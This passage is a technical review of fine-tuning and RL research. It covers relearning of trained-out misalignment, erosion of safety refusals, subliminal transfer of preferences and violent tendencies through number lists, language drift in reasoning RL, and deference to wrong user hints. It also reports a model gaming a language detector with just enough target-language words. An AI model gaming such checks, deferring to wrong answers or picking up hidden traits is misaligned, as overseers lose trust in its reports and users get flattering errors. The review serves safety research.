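A developer who misses the safe checkpoint might try to reverse the damage by finetuning on good replies. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how completely this works. They trained a trait into a model, trained it out and then trained it back in. Their data were film reviews with positive or negative sentiment, safe and unsafe replies to dangerous requests, and harmful or correct advice. They produced emergent misalignment with the harmful advice and did not test insecure code.

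The researchers first taught base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B to follow instructions. Each stage used 8,192 examples and a very low learning rate. The first stage lasted 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. With four GPUs processing four examples each, a batch probably held 16 examples, so the longest version would have made two passes through the data.

In the second stage, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment, however long the first stage had lasted. In the third stage, the misalignment returned faster the longer the model had originally trained on it, an effect the researchers call "rehearsal priming".

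To make the last comparison fair, they started the third stage from checkpoints at which the trait was back at its original rate. They tested every step near that point and accepted a difference of at most 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment, and 3 points for misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts. Although the checkpoints behaved alike on the test, they relearned the trait at different speeds.

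#### Why reversal might be fast

Huang and colleagues extend Ren and Sutherland's formula from single replies to the trait rate S. In the simplest case, replies are single words and the network treats all words as unrelated. One training step then changes the rate by

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[(q^+ - q^-)\cdot d \;-\; S\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i (q^-_i)^2\Big]$$

Here q⁺ is the model's distribution over words that show the trait, q⁻ is its distribution over the other words, and d is the distribution of the training replies. The researchers call the first term in the brackets the driving force, because it depends on the data, and call the other two the rebound force. The factor S(1−S) makes the rate change slowly near 0% and 100%.

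If there is only one word of each kind and a share r of training replies show the trait, the brackets reduce to 2(r − S). The rate therefore stops changing when it equals the share in the data, as in the earlier example of Spanish and French. Despite its name, the rebound part, 1 − 2S, pushes the rate towards 50% rather than back to where it started, because it does not depend on the original model.

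Because of the squared terms, a trait learned from varied replies should resist reversal better. The sum for q⁺ is 1 if all trait replies are the same word, but 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten words. To test this prediction, the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests using one fixed sentence, ten similar sentences, ordinary varied replies, or replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers compared models at equal safety rates, so the lower starting point of the less varied groups does not explain this.

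#### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), offer a rival explanation called elasticity. They treat a language model as a compression program. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so texts to which the model assigns higher probability take fewer bits. They argue that a finetuned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution under further training, and that this tendency grows with the size of the model and its data.

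On a simple reading of this account, a model whose behaviour has returned to its original rate should also have regained its original probabilities. Huang and colleagues checked this in Gemma-2-2B by computing the average per-token log-probability of the first-stage replies at the matched checkpoints. The table gives the mean over three random seeds.

| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
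|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Safe replies | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Harmful advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The probabilities did not return to their original values, and for reviews and safe replies they were higher after a longer first stage in all three seeds. The results for harmful advice are noisier. Small per-token differences accumulate over a reply. Between 128 and 1,024 steps, the natural log-probability of the safe replies rose by about 0.1 per token, which makes a 100-token reply about 22,000 times as likely.

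Huang and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards the pretraining distribution alone can't explain them. The first column is weak evidence for this, because that model had no second stage either. After learning to write positive reviews, a model trains on negative ones, which also teach it how film reviews sound. This could raise the probability of positive reviews even if the model had kept nothing from the first stage. A model trained only on the second-stage data would be a better baseline.

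The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is more convincing, but a longer first stage may also require a longer second stage to bring the trait back to its original rate. The total amount of training on film reviews could then explain part of the increase. The faster relearning in the third stage is the strongest evidence that some of the trait remains. It also matters more in practice, because a few harmful examples may be enough to misalign a model again even after a developer has trained the misalignment out and sees normal answers.

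Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Initially, about 40 good examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

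Length could also have affected Huang's safety experiment, where the safe replies came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from a different source. A model that learns to recognise one source by its style may switch between behaviours faster. This objection applies less to the film reviews, since both kinds came from the same website. A longer first stage made relearning faster there too.

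## Training on number sequences: trait changes with and without a signal in the data

The replies in the insecure-code experiments contained security flaws, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a preference from data with no visible connection to it. They call this subliminal learning. They give one model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then finetune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt and ask it to name its favourite animal.

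*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that students of a teacher model that favoured owls chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Violent tendencies can spread in the same way. The effect was less consistent in open-weight models, where Cloud's group found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). It was also reliable only when teacher and student started from the same model.

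### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues explain the shared starting point with an argument about gradient steps. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the starting model after one small change to its weights, Δ_T, that makes it like owls. On any prompt, this shifts the teacher's output scores by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how strongly each score responds to each weight. The student starts from the same weights and takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. That step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, so

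$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves slightly in the same direction, even if the prompt is unrelated to owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product can be negative.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether this single-step result holds over a whole training run, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The student was trained only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient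 for recognising digits. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. This weak but persistent agreement was enough to teach the student to recognise digits. When the researchers removed the shared component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the teacher just as well.

The argument also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, whereas the number experiments often put it in a system prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, address that case. For each list of numbers, they measure how much more likely the biased system prompt makes it:

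$$G = \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral prompts})$$

A single list can have a negative G, but the average over lists sampled from the biased teacher cannot be negative. Training on such lists should slowly move the student towards behaving as if it had the biased prompt. At the start of training, G correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of one update on the student. After 200 steps, the correlation between G and the total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. The second correlation is higher partly because it compares averages of ten large groups of lists rather than single lists, but consistent effects also add up over 200 steps, while random ones partly cancel. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models.

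Not every result supports the role of the starting weights. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a research post, describes an experiment on five versions of a small language model trained from different random seeds, and reports no clear advantage when the teacher and student had the same seed. Two of the five versions were good at both teaching and learning the trait, and the others were not. The experiment used preference pairs and DPO, so its results may not apply to number lists.

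### Twenty steps or a thousand

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked the preference through training in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One set of experiments used number lists and 12 animals. The other used eight animals and the teacher's written reasoning on GSM8K problems, which never mentioned the animal. At each checkpoint, they computed the probability that a reply begins with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

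The preference can appear very early. *Liminal Training*, an earlier workshop paper, describes a spike within the first 10 to 20 steps in two small Qwen models. One of the later runs, with Gemma-3-4B, also suggests a fast change. Only 88 reasoning examples from the raven-loving teacher remained after filtering, so three epochs with batches of 16 took fewer than 20 steps. The probability of "raven" still rose from 18% to 39%.

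Many curves did not rise steadily, and some spiked and then fell. The final effect also varied widely between animals. Training on number lists raised the probability of "eagle" in Qwen2.5-3B from 0.5% to 52%, while no animal in Llama-3-8B gained more than 3 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, "dog" fell from 10% to 2% after training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for dogs.

Some of this may come from the measure, which counts only replies that open with the animal's name. A student that learned to answer "I love dogs" would therefore appear to like dogs less. In Llama-3-8B, the scores for "owl" and "ox" are also suspiciously similar, at 4.80% and 4.79% before finetuning and 4.63% and 4.62% after training on unbiased lists. Perhaps these scores mostly reflect an opening token that the two words share.

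Transfer can also take much longer. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at middle ranks of the LoRA adapter, where rank sets how many weights the adapter adds, and that it disappeared with full finetuning, which trains all of the model's weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a later research post, objects that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. With a suitable rate for each rank and far more data, up to a million lists, the preference transferred at every rank and with full finetuning.

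In one full-finetuning run on 500,000 lists, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but it appeared in almost no sampled replies for about a thousand steps, after which its rate rose sharply. This is probably because the sampler chose only among the 20 most likely tokens, which a second cut-off narrowed further, so "cat" could not appear until it was likely enough to pass both limits.

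The post's other experiments suggest that the variety of the lists matters more than the number of training steps. Forty passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800. The post's results are consistent with Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the preference depends on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of replies under the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The rate before finetuning was 9%.

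### Drift without a biased teacher

To find out how much of the change came from the teacher's preference, Yanagisawa and colleagues also finetuned each model on data from a teacher with no preference. The probabilities changed even though this data carried no signal. Some rose, others fell, and a few spiked and then came back down. In Qwen2.5-3B, training on unbiased reasoning cut the probability of "dog" from 20% to 11% and raised that of "wolf" from 1.8% to 3.3%.

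Animal preferences shifted much less with number lists than with reasoning data, and the error term in Ren and Sutherland's formula may explain why. A model that trains on its own ordinary replies already gives them the right probabilities on average, so the updates mostly cancel. The reasoning data differ from ordinary replies because the researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers. Training on the remaining solutions raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 30% to 61%. That required changes to the weights, which shifted the animal preferences as a side effect.

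Traits that started out more probable also fluctuated more. For each combination of model and animal, Yanagisawa and colleagues compared the animal's starting probability with the standard deviation of its probability curve in the control run. The correlation was 0.83 across 40 combinations with reasoning data and 0.87 across 60 with number lists. Based on the fitted slopes, an animal that started at 20% would vary by roughly 1.5 percentage points with reasoning data and 0.3 with number lists.

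Common preferences may vary more in percentage points without being less stable, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability far more at 20% than at 1%. If the log-odds of every animal varied by 0.09, an animal at 20% would vary by 1.4 points and one at 1% by 0.09 points, close to the slope for reasoning data. Plotting the control curves in log-odds would show whether this effect explains the whole difference. The 40 or 60 combinations are also not independent, because the animals are alternatives for the same first word of the reply.

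### Subtracting the control curve

Because of this drift, a comparison with the starting model can give the wrong size for an effect, or even the wrong sign. The biased run and the control run start from the same model, so the starting value drops out and the effect of the signal at step t is

$$D(t) = P_{\text{biased}}(t) - P_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Suppose an animal starts at 16%, and at step 20 it has reached 22% in the biased run and 20% in the control run. The raw change is 6 points, but only 2 of them come from the signal. The same subtraction applied to Yanagisawa's summary values for reasoning data gives:

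| Model and animal | Before | Control run | Biased run | Raw change (points) | Biased minus control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dog | 16.0% | 12.8% | 13.1% | −2.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, wolf | 3.6% | 5.0% | 9.0% | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cat | 8.7% | 6.6% | 10.5% | +1.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dragon | 8.8% | 10.6% | 9.8% | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, wolf | 3.1% | 2.7% | 56.6% | +53.6 | +54.0 |

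The smallest model's preference for dogs fell after training on number sequences from a dog-loving teacher, but it fell by about as much in the control, which had no signal in its data. The remaining 0.3-point difference is within the reported uncertainty. Drift that occurs without a signal also hid half of the teacher's effect on "cat" in Qwen2.5-3B, but it made little difference to the result for wolves in Gemma.

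The answer also depends on the control. Yanagisawa's group also finetuned the models on random numbers that no teacher had generated. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the share of "dog" answers from 10.2% to 2.1%, close to the 1.8% after training on lists from the dog-loving teacher. Training on lists from the unbiased teacher left it at 10.0%. The drop may therefore be a general effect of training this model on unfamiliar numbers, which would not show up in a control that uses the model's own ordinary lists.

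Even in random lists, individual numbers can push a model towards or away from a trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a target animal. They then left selected numbers out of the loss, and the model's favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs with different seeds. An ordinary list probably contains many numbers that push in each direction, and any drift would be their net effect.

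The post on confusion matrices proposes a stricter comparison. Researchers train one student for each of several preferences and test every student for all of them. They then fit the change in trait j for student i as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + \text{noise}$$

Here μ is the overall average, r_i accounts for a student that scores high on every trait, and c_j accounts for a trait that rises in every student. The bracket equals 1 when the student's teacher had the tested trait and 0 otherwise, so a positive γ means that students acquire their own teacher's preference in particular. This would work well for the dog example, because students of eagle-loving or panda-loving teachers also train on slightly unfamiliar lists. This approach also makes it harder to report only the animals that happened to transfer.

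### Holding the model close to its starting point

If much of the change happens early, restraining the model early might prevent it. Yanagisawa and colleagues call their version of this approach "liminal training". They add a term to the usual SFT loss that penalises the model for moving its next-token probabilities in the training replies away from those of the original model. The penalty has full weight during the first of three epochs, then fades to zero by the end of training.

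The penalty reduced the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2 with number lists. With reasoning data, it reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the curves generally stayed closer to the controls. GSM8K accuracy still improved by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty. Number lists have no such task score, so the smaller rise there could partly mean that the student learned less of everything. The protection was also incomplete, as the probability of "wolf" in Gemma-3-4B still reached 23%. Stopping training when the loss on held-out data levelled off did not prevent transfer.

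The researchers also tried the penalty on a visible trait. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on French solutions to GSM8K problems and tested it with English questions. Without a penalty, the share of French replies rose from 5.5% to over 90% within 100 steps. The initial 5.5% includes mistakes by the language detector.

| When the penalty applies | French replies, average over the run | GSM8K accuracy |
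|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Accuracy started at 29.3%, and an early penalty kept most of the gain. The comparison is unfair to the late penalty because it cannot affect the first two epochs, so the average for the run would be high even if French disappeared completely in the third. The low accuracy is better evidence against the late penalty.

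In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training mostly delayed the trait. Learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and final accuracy was 49%, compared with 55% without the penalty. The French result looks more durable, because the share of French stayed low through two epochs with no penalty.

Liu and colleagues penalise only movement along the direction associated with the unwanted trait, and only beyond a set range. This cut the rate of malicious replies from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. Their method requires the developer to know which trait to measure, whereas liminal training also applies to traits nobody has thought to look for.

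## Reinforcement learning of reasoning: output language, format and words such as "wait"

Training a model to reason with RL can change the language and style of its reasoning, sometimes within one pass through the training questions, even when a program checks only whether the final answer is correct.

### Why unscored habits change

Most of the experiments below use GRPO. If reply i in a group of replies to the same question earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

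$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Each update makes every token more likely in replies with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one. It treats the step that solved the problem and the language of that step alike.

Suppose a group of 16 replies has eight in English, six of them correct, and eight that mix English and Chinese, four of them correct. Each correct reply has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, so the average advantage is +0.26 for English replies and −0.26 for mixed ones. The update therefore favours English, although nobody scored the language. In general, how an update changes an unscored trait depends on the trait's covariance with the reward.

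Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced this effect deliberately. They finetuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as either Alice or Bob, each about half the time. Alice answered correctly if the prompt had the label A and refused if it had the label B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran RL on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to introduce itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the underlying questions were the same. In another version, the two characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, and RL on either label again lowered performance on the other.

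### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of an unplanned change in language is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly after pretraining, without SFT. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between set tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 replies each. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to pretraining on several languages, mainly those two.

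For the next model, R1, the company first finetuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran RL with an additional reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}$$

The team added the language reward to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct reply with 80% of its words in the target language earns 1.8, and a wrong reply entirely in the target language earns 1. The language reward should matter most on easy questions. If all 16 replies are correct, only the language reward separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If half the replies have 90% of their words in the target language and half have 100%, their advantages are −1 and +1.

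DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model it had already finetuned on reasoning examples. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined over training without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding accuracy because people find the output more readable. The effect on accuracy could be different for a model like R1-Zero, which had no SFT to steer its language.

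### Which language wins

Mixed-language reasoning may spread because it is more often correct. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests this on successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. On English mathematics problems, its measure of language mixing rose from 25% to 100% during training. Within groups of replies to the same question, those that switched language also scored higher on average than those in a single language, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap. Reply length might explain it, because longer replies have more opportunities to switch language and may also be more thorough.

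GRPO can also push a model towards a single language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), reasoning drifted towards the language that dominated pretraining. The drift was minimal for Chinese and Japanese, moderate for Korean and catastrophic for Thai and Ukrainian. One model kept its language when trained only on school arithmetic, but switched once the researchers added harder problems. *LANG* (2026) reports a similar drift into English when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is trained without the paper's language-consistency reward.

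These results are consistent with RL favouring whichever language or mixture of languages gives more correct answers. A model that reasons poorly in Thai gains a lot by switching to English, especially on hard problems. Countermeasures in *Cross-lingual Collapse* partly prevented the switch but lost much of the accuracy that GRPO had added, as expected if the switch was improving accuracy.

Task difficulty also affects output language after training. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that reasoning models keep to the requested language less consistently as tasks become harder, while the other models it tests remain comparatively stable. Letting a model reason in any language didn't solve the problem. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still gave its final answer in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages.

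Evidence on whether mixing languages helps is weaker. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), an analysis of over 80,000 pieces of reasoning, associates correct answers with mostly English reasoning, accurate switches and a more even mix of languages, and wrong answers with frequent switching. *x1* (2026) reports a net benefit on a hard mathematics test of 0.85% for samples in which mixing increased and 0.11% for those in which it decreased. On an easier test, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. These are correlations, and the difference on the easier test is tiny, so neither paper establishes that switching language causes better answers. If some switches do help, a reward based on the share of target-language words penalises them along with the useless ones.

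Later projects have weighted language differently. According to *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), CURE-Med, a medical project in 13 languages, gives correctness a weight of 0.65, language 0.30 and format 0.05, so a correct answer in the wrong language scores higher than a wrong answer in the right one. M-Thinker makes its reward depend on passing a language check, and adds a reward for reasoning that matches the model's own English reasoning.

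A model can exploit an all-or-nothing check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) finds that M-Thinker's reasoning often contains Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's reward should be harder to exploit this way, because each foreign word lowers the score.

### One format out of several

DeepSeek's pretraining data are not public, so it is hard to tell how much of a habit was there before RL. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters. All the mixtures in the table below contained general mathematical text and code, plus two or three sets of solved problems in recognisable formats:

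- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, solved by a Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved by code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary language.

The researchers then ran RL on the training questions of GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. They mostly used PPO, an older method that GRPO simplifies. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first of ten epochs (about 7,500 questions). Accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

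| Model size | Solved problems in pretraining | Winning format | Situation before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM | TinyGSM most accurate |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Ordinary language | Ordinary language least common, TinyGSM more accurate |
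| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary language | TinyGSM more accurate |

The most common format doesn't necessarily win, as the second row shows. In most of the small models, the format with the highest accuracy before RL won, but this wasn't true in the last three rows. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. Its accuracy in that format may therefore have had more room to improve during RL.

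The third row is harder to explain, because the switch there lowered overall accuracy. The researchers call it a failure of RL. It is probably not just an unlucky run, because a GRPO run from the same starting model also switched to OpenMathInstruct1, and accuracy collapsed again.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if each format has a fixed accuracy and RL changes only how often the model uses each one, every format with less than the highest accuracy eventually disappears. In the last three rows, a format that started with lower accuracy became dominant, so either accuracies changed during training or the updates did more than change how often the model used each format.

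RL also made smaller details more consistent. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially varied the quotation marks around the comment that opens each function, but during RL it converged on one kind. This choice should not affect whether the code gives the right answer.

The training method affects how complete the switch is. Under PPO, a stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model preserved some ordinary-language solutions, with about the same accuracy. In expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem, finetuned the original model on the correct ones, then repeated the process. This produced only a mild shift in format. They suspect this is because each round starts again from the original model, so changes don't accumulate as they do in PPO.

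Settling on one format can also hurt performance. With the standard penalty, the share of questions that the first model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which switched almost entirely from code to ordinary language during RL. Their scores improved on AIME and MATH500, where ordinary language had been more accurate from the start, but fell on Minerva, where code had been more accurate.

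### Counting "wait"

R1-Zero also used more words that suggest reflection as training progressed. DeepSeek counted ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and their count rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. But "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and concludes that models learn different forms of reflection at different stages.

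Part of the increase in reflective words could have a simpler explanation: replies grew much longer during the run, so the count would have risen even if the rate had stayed the same. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum reply length to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. The spike in "wait" came at about the same time. Counts per thousand tokens would separate a change in vocabulary from a change in length.

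### Straight lines in log-probability

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of length by scoring fixed texts. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a check on the final answer.) They had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of their questions from AIME 2024, and scored every token at each checkpoint. They then fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability over training and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

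The R² values clustered near 0.8. In the plotted examples, the log-probabilities of "wait" and "but" rise steadily, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fall. These are particular occurrences of the words, chosen because they change in a nearly straight line, so they don't show that RL makes "alternatively" less likely everywhere. Many tokens in routine calculations barely changed, and others changed a lot but irregularly.

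The pattern held in 12 RL runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three RL methods. The median R² for tokens ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, compared with 0.34 in an SFT run. But the SFT run's learning rate was at least 100 times that of any RL run with the standard optimiser, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference.

R² near 0.8 is also weaker evidence of steady change than it sounds. Suppose a log-probability is flat, jumps once and is flat again. If the jump comes after a fraction a of the run, a straight line fitted to many evenly spaced checkpoints has

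$$R^2 = 3a(1-a)$$

A jump halfway through the run gives a linearity score of 0.75, above the 0.7 that Wang's group treats as strong linearity, while a jump after a tenth of the run gives only 0.27. High scores therefore make very early jumps unlikely for most tokens, but don't rule out a jump near the middle.

Prediction is a stricter test, because a straight line through two early checkpoints would miss a later jump. Wang and colleagues extended the model's output scores along such a line. Answering test questions with the extended scores gave an average accuracy of 46.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% after ordinary RL. They also extended the weights, alternating 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. This reached 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training took 1,100 steps. Extending the weights too far made the model worse.

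They attribute the straight lines to noise in the reward, which penalises correct steps in wrong answers and reinforces mistakes in replies that still reach the right answer. Over many replies, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a consistent push towards patterns that are common in correct replies. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the direction of some updates. The median R² for the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 in the RL runs. Noise seems to contribute, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

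### From steady change to a quick switch

A nearly straight line in log-probability is compatible with a sudden rise in how often a word appears, for the same reason that steady log-odds can produce a steep trait rate. Suppose a reply has 500 places where "wait" could occur, and its log-probability at each rises steadily from −12 to −4 over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. With these made-up values, the expected count per reply is:

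| Step | Log-probability at each place | Expected number of "wait" per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.0 | 0.003 |
| 4,000 | −8.9 | 0.07 |
| 7,000 | −6.6 | 0.7 |
| 8,000 | −5.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,400 | −4.0 | 9.2 |

This resembles DeepSeek's description. The word "wait" is almost absent early on, appears occasionally in the middle and becomes sharply more frequent at the end, even though reply length stays constant and nothing special happens at step 8,000.

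A format that already appears in many replies needs a much smaller rise in log-odds to become dominant. In the second row of the format table, TinyGSM started at 28% and OpenMathInstruct1 at 62%, so the log-odds of TinyGSM against OpenMathInstruct1 were −0.8. For TinyGSM to make up 95% of the replies in these two formats, the log-odds must reach +2.9, a rise of 3.7, while the log-probability of "wait" in the example has to rise by 8. Even at the same steady pace, the format would switch in less than half the time.

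The theory of Barzdukas and colleagues makes the switch sharper still. If a share w of replies uses the first of two formats, and the formats have fixed accuracies r₁ and r₂, their equations give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w}{1-w} = 2w(1-w)(r_1-r_2)$$

The log-odds of a format change about 25 times as fast when the model uses it 50% of the time as when it uses it 1% of the time, because a rarely used format seldom appears among the samples that RL compares. Under a different update rule, natural gradient, the log-odds would change at a constant rate. Either rule can produce a fast switch between two common formats, but under the first rule a rare format could stay rare for a long time before it takes over.

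The two kinds of experiment also cover different stages of training. At least nine of Wang's 12 runs began with models already finetuned to reason, which had probably settled on a format before RL started. The models in *Echo Chamber* began RL with several formats still in use. One of Wang's runs started from a pretrained model without SFT, and its median token R² was 0.83, so nearly straight lines don't require earlier finetuning. But that median covers every token in the solutions, and a reply's format may depend on only its first few tokens, which could change abruptly without affecting the median.

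## Reward for correct answers and deference to wrong hints

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can teach it to repeat a user's mistakes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used RL to train a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's guess at the answer. When the guesses in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong guess in a test.

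When a trait that the reward does not target becomes more or less common, the researchers call it "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to animal breeding. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. To track such side effects in language models, the researchers use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes.

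### The Price equation

The trait score s of a reply measures how much of a trait the reply has. For example, a Spanish reply might score 1 and any other reply 0. The trait level T is the average score over all prompts and replies, with each reply counted in proportion to its probability. For a yes-or-no trait, T is the true trait rate. The weight ω of a reply is its probability after an update divided by its probability before, so log ω is the change in log-probability that Ren and Sutherland's formula approximates.

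Since the new probability is ω times the old one, an average under the new model equals an average under the old model with each reply multiplied by ω. The weights themselves average 1, because the new probabilities must sum to one. If the update also changes a reply's score from s to s + Δs, the change in trait level is

$$\Delta T = E[\omega(s+\Delta s)] - E[s] = \underbrace{E[\omega s] - E[\omega]\,E[s]}_{\text{Cov}(\omega,\,s)} + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

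where E is the average under the old model. The covariance, or selection term, is positive if replies with the trait gain more probability than others. The last term, called transmission, covers changes in the scoring of the same reply. A Spanish reply is Spanish whichever checkpoint produced it, so transmission is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.

Suppose 20% of replies show a trait, and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The average of ωs is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the new level is 30%. Subtracting the old level of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.1. The other replies fall from 80% to 70%, so their average weight is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

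For any yes-or-no trait, the covariance can also be written as

$$\Delta T = T(1-T)(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

where ω₁ is the average weight of replies with the trait and ω₀ that of the rest. In the example, this is 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.1. The same gap in weights would add only 0.6 percentage points to a trait at 1%.
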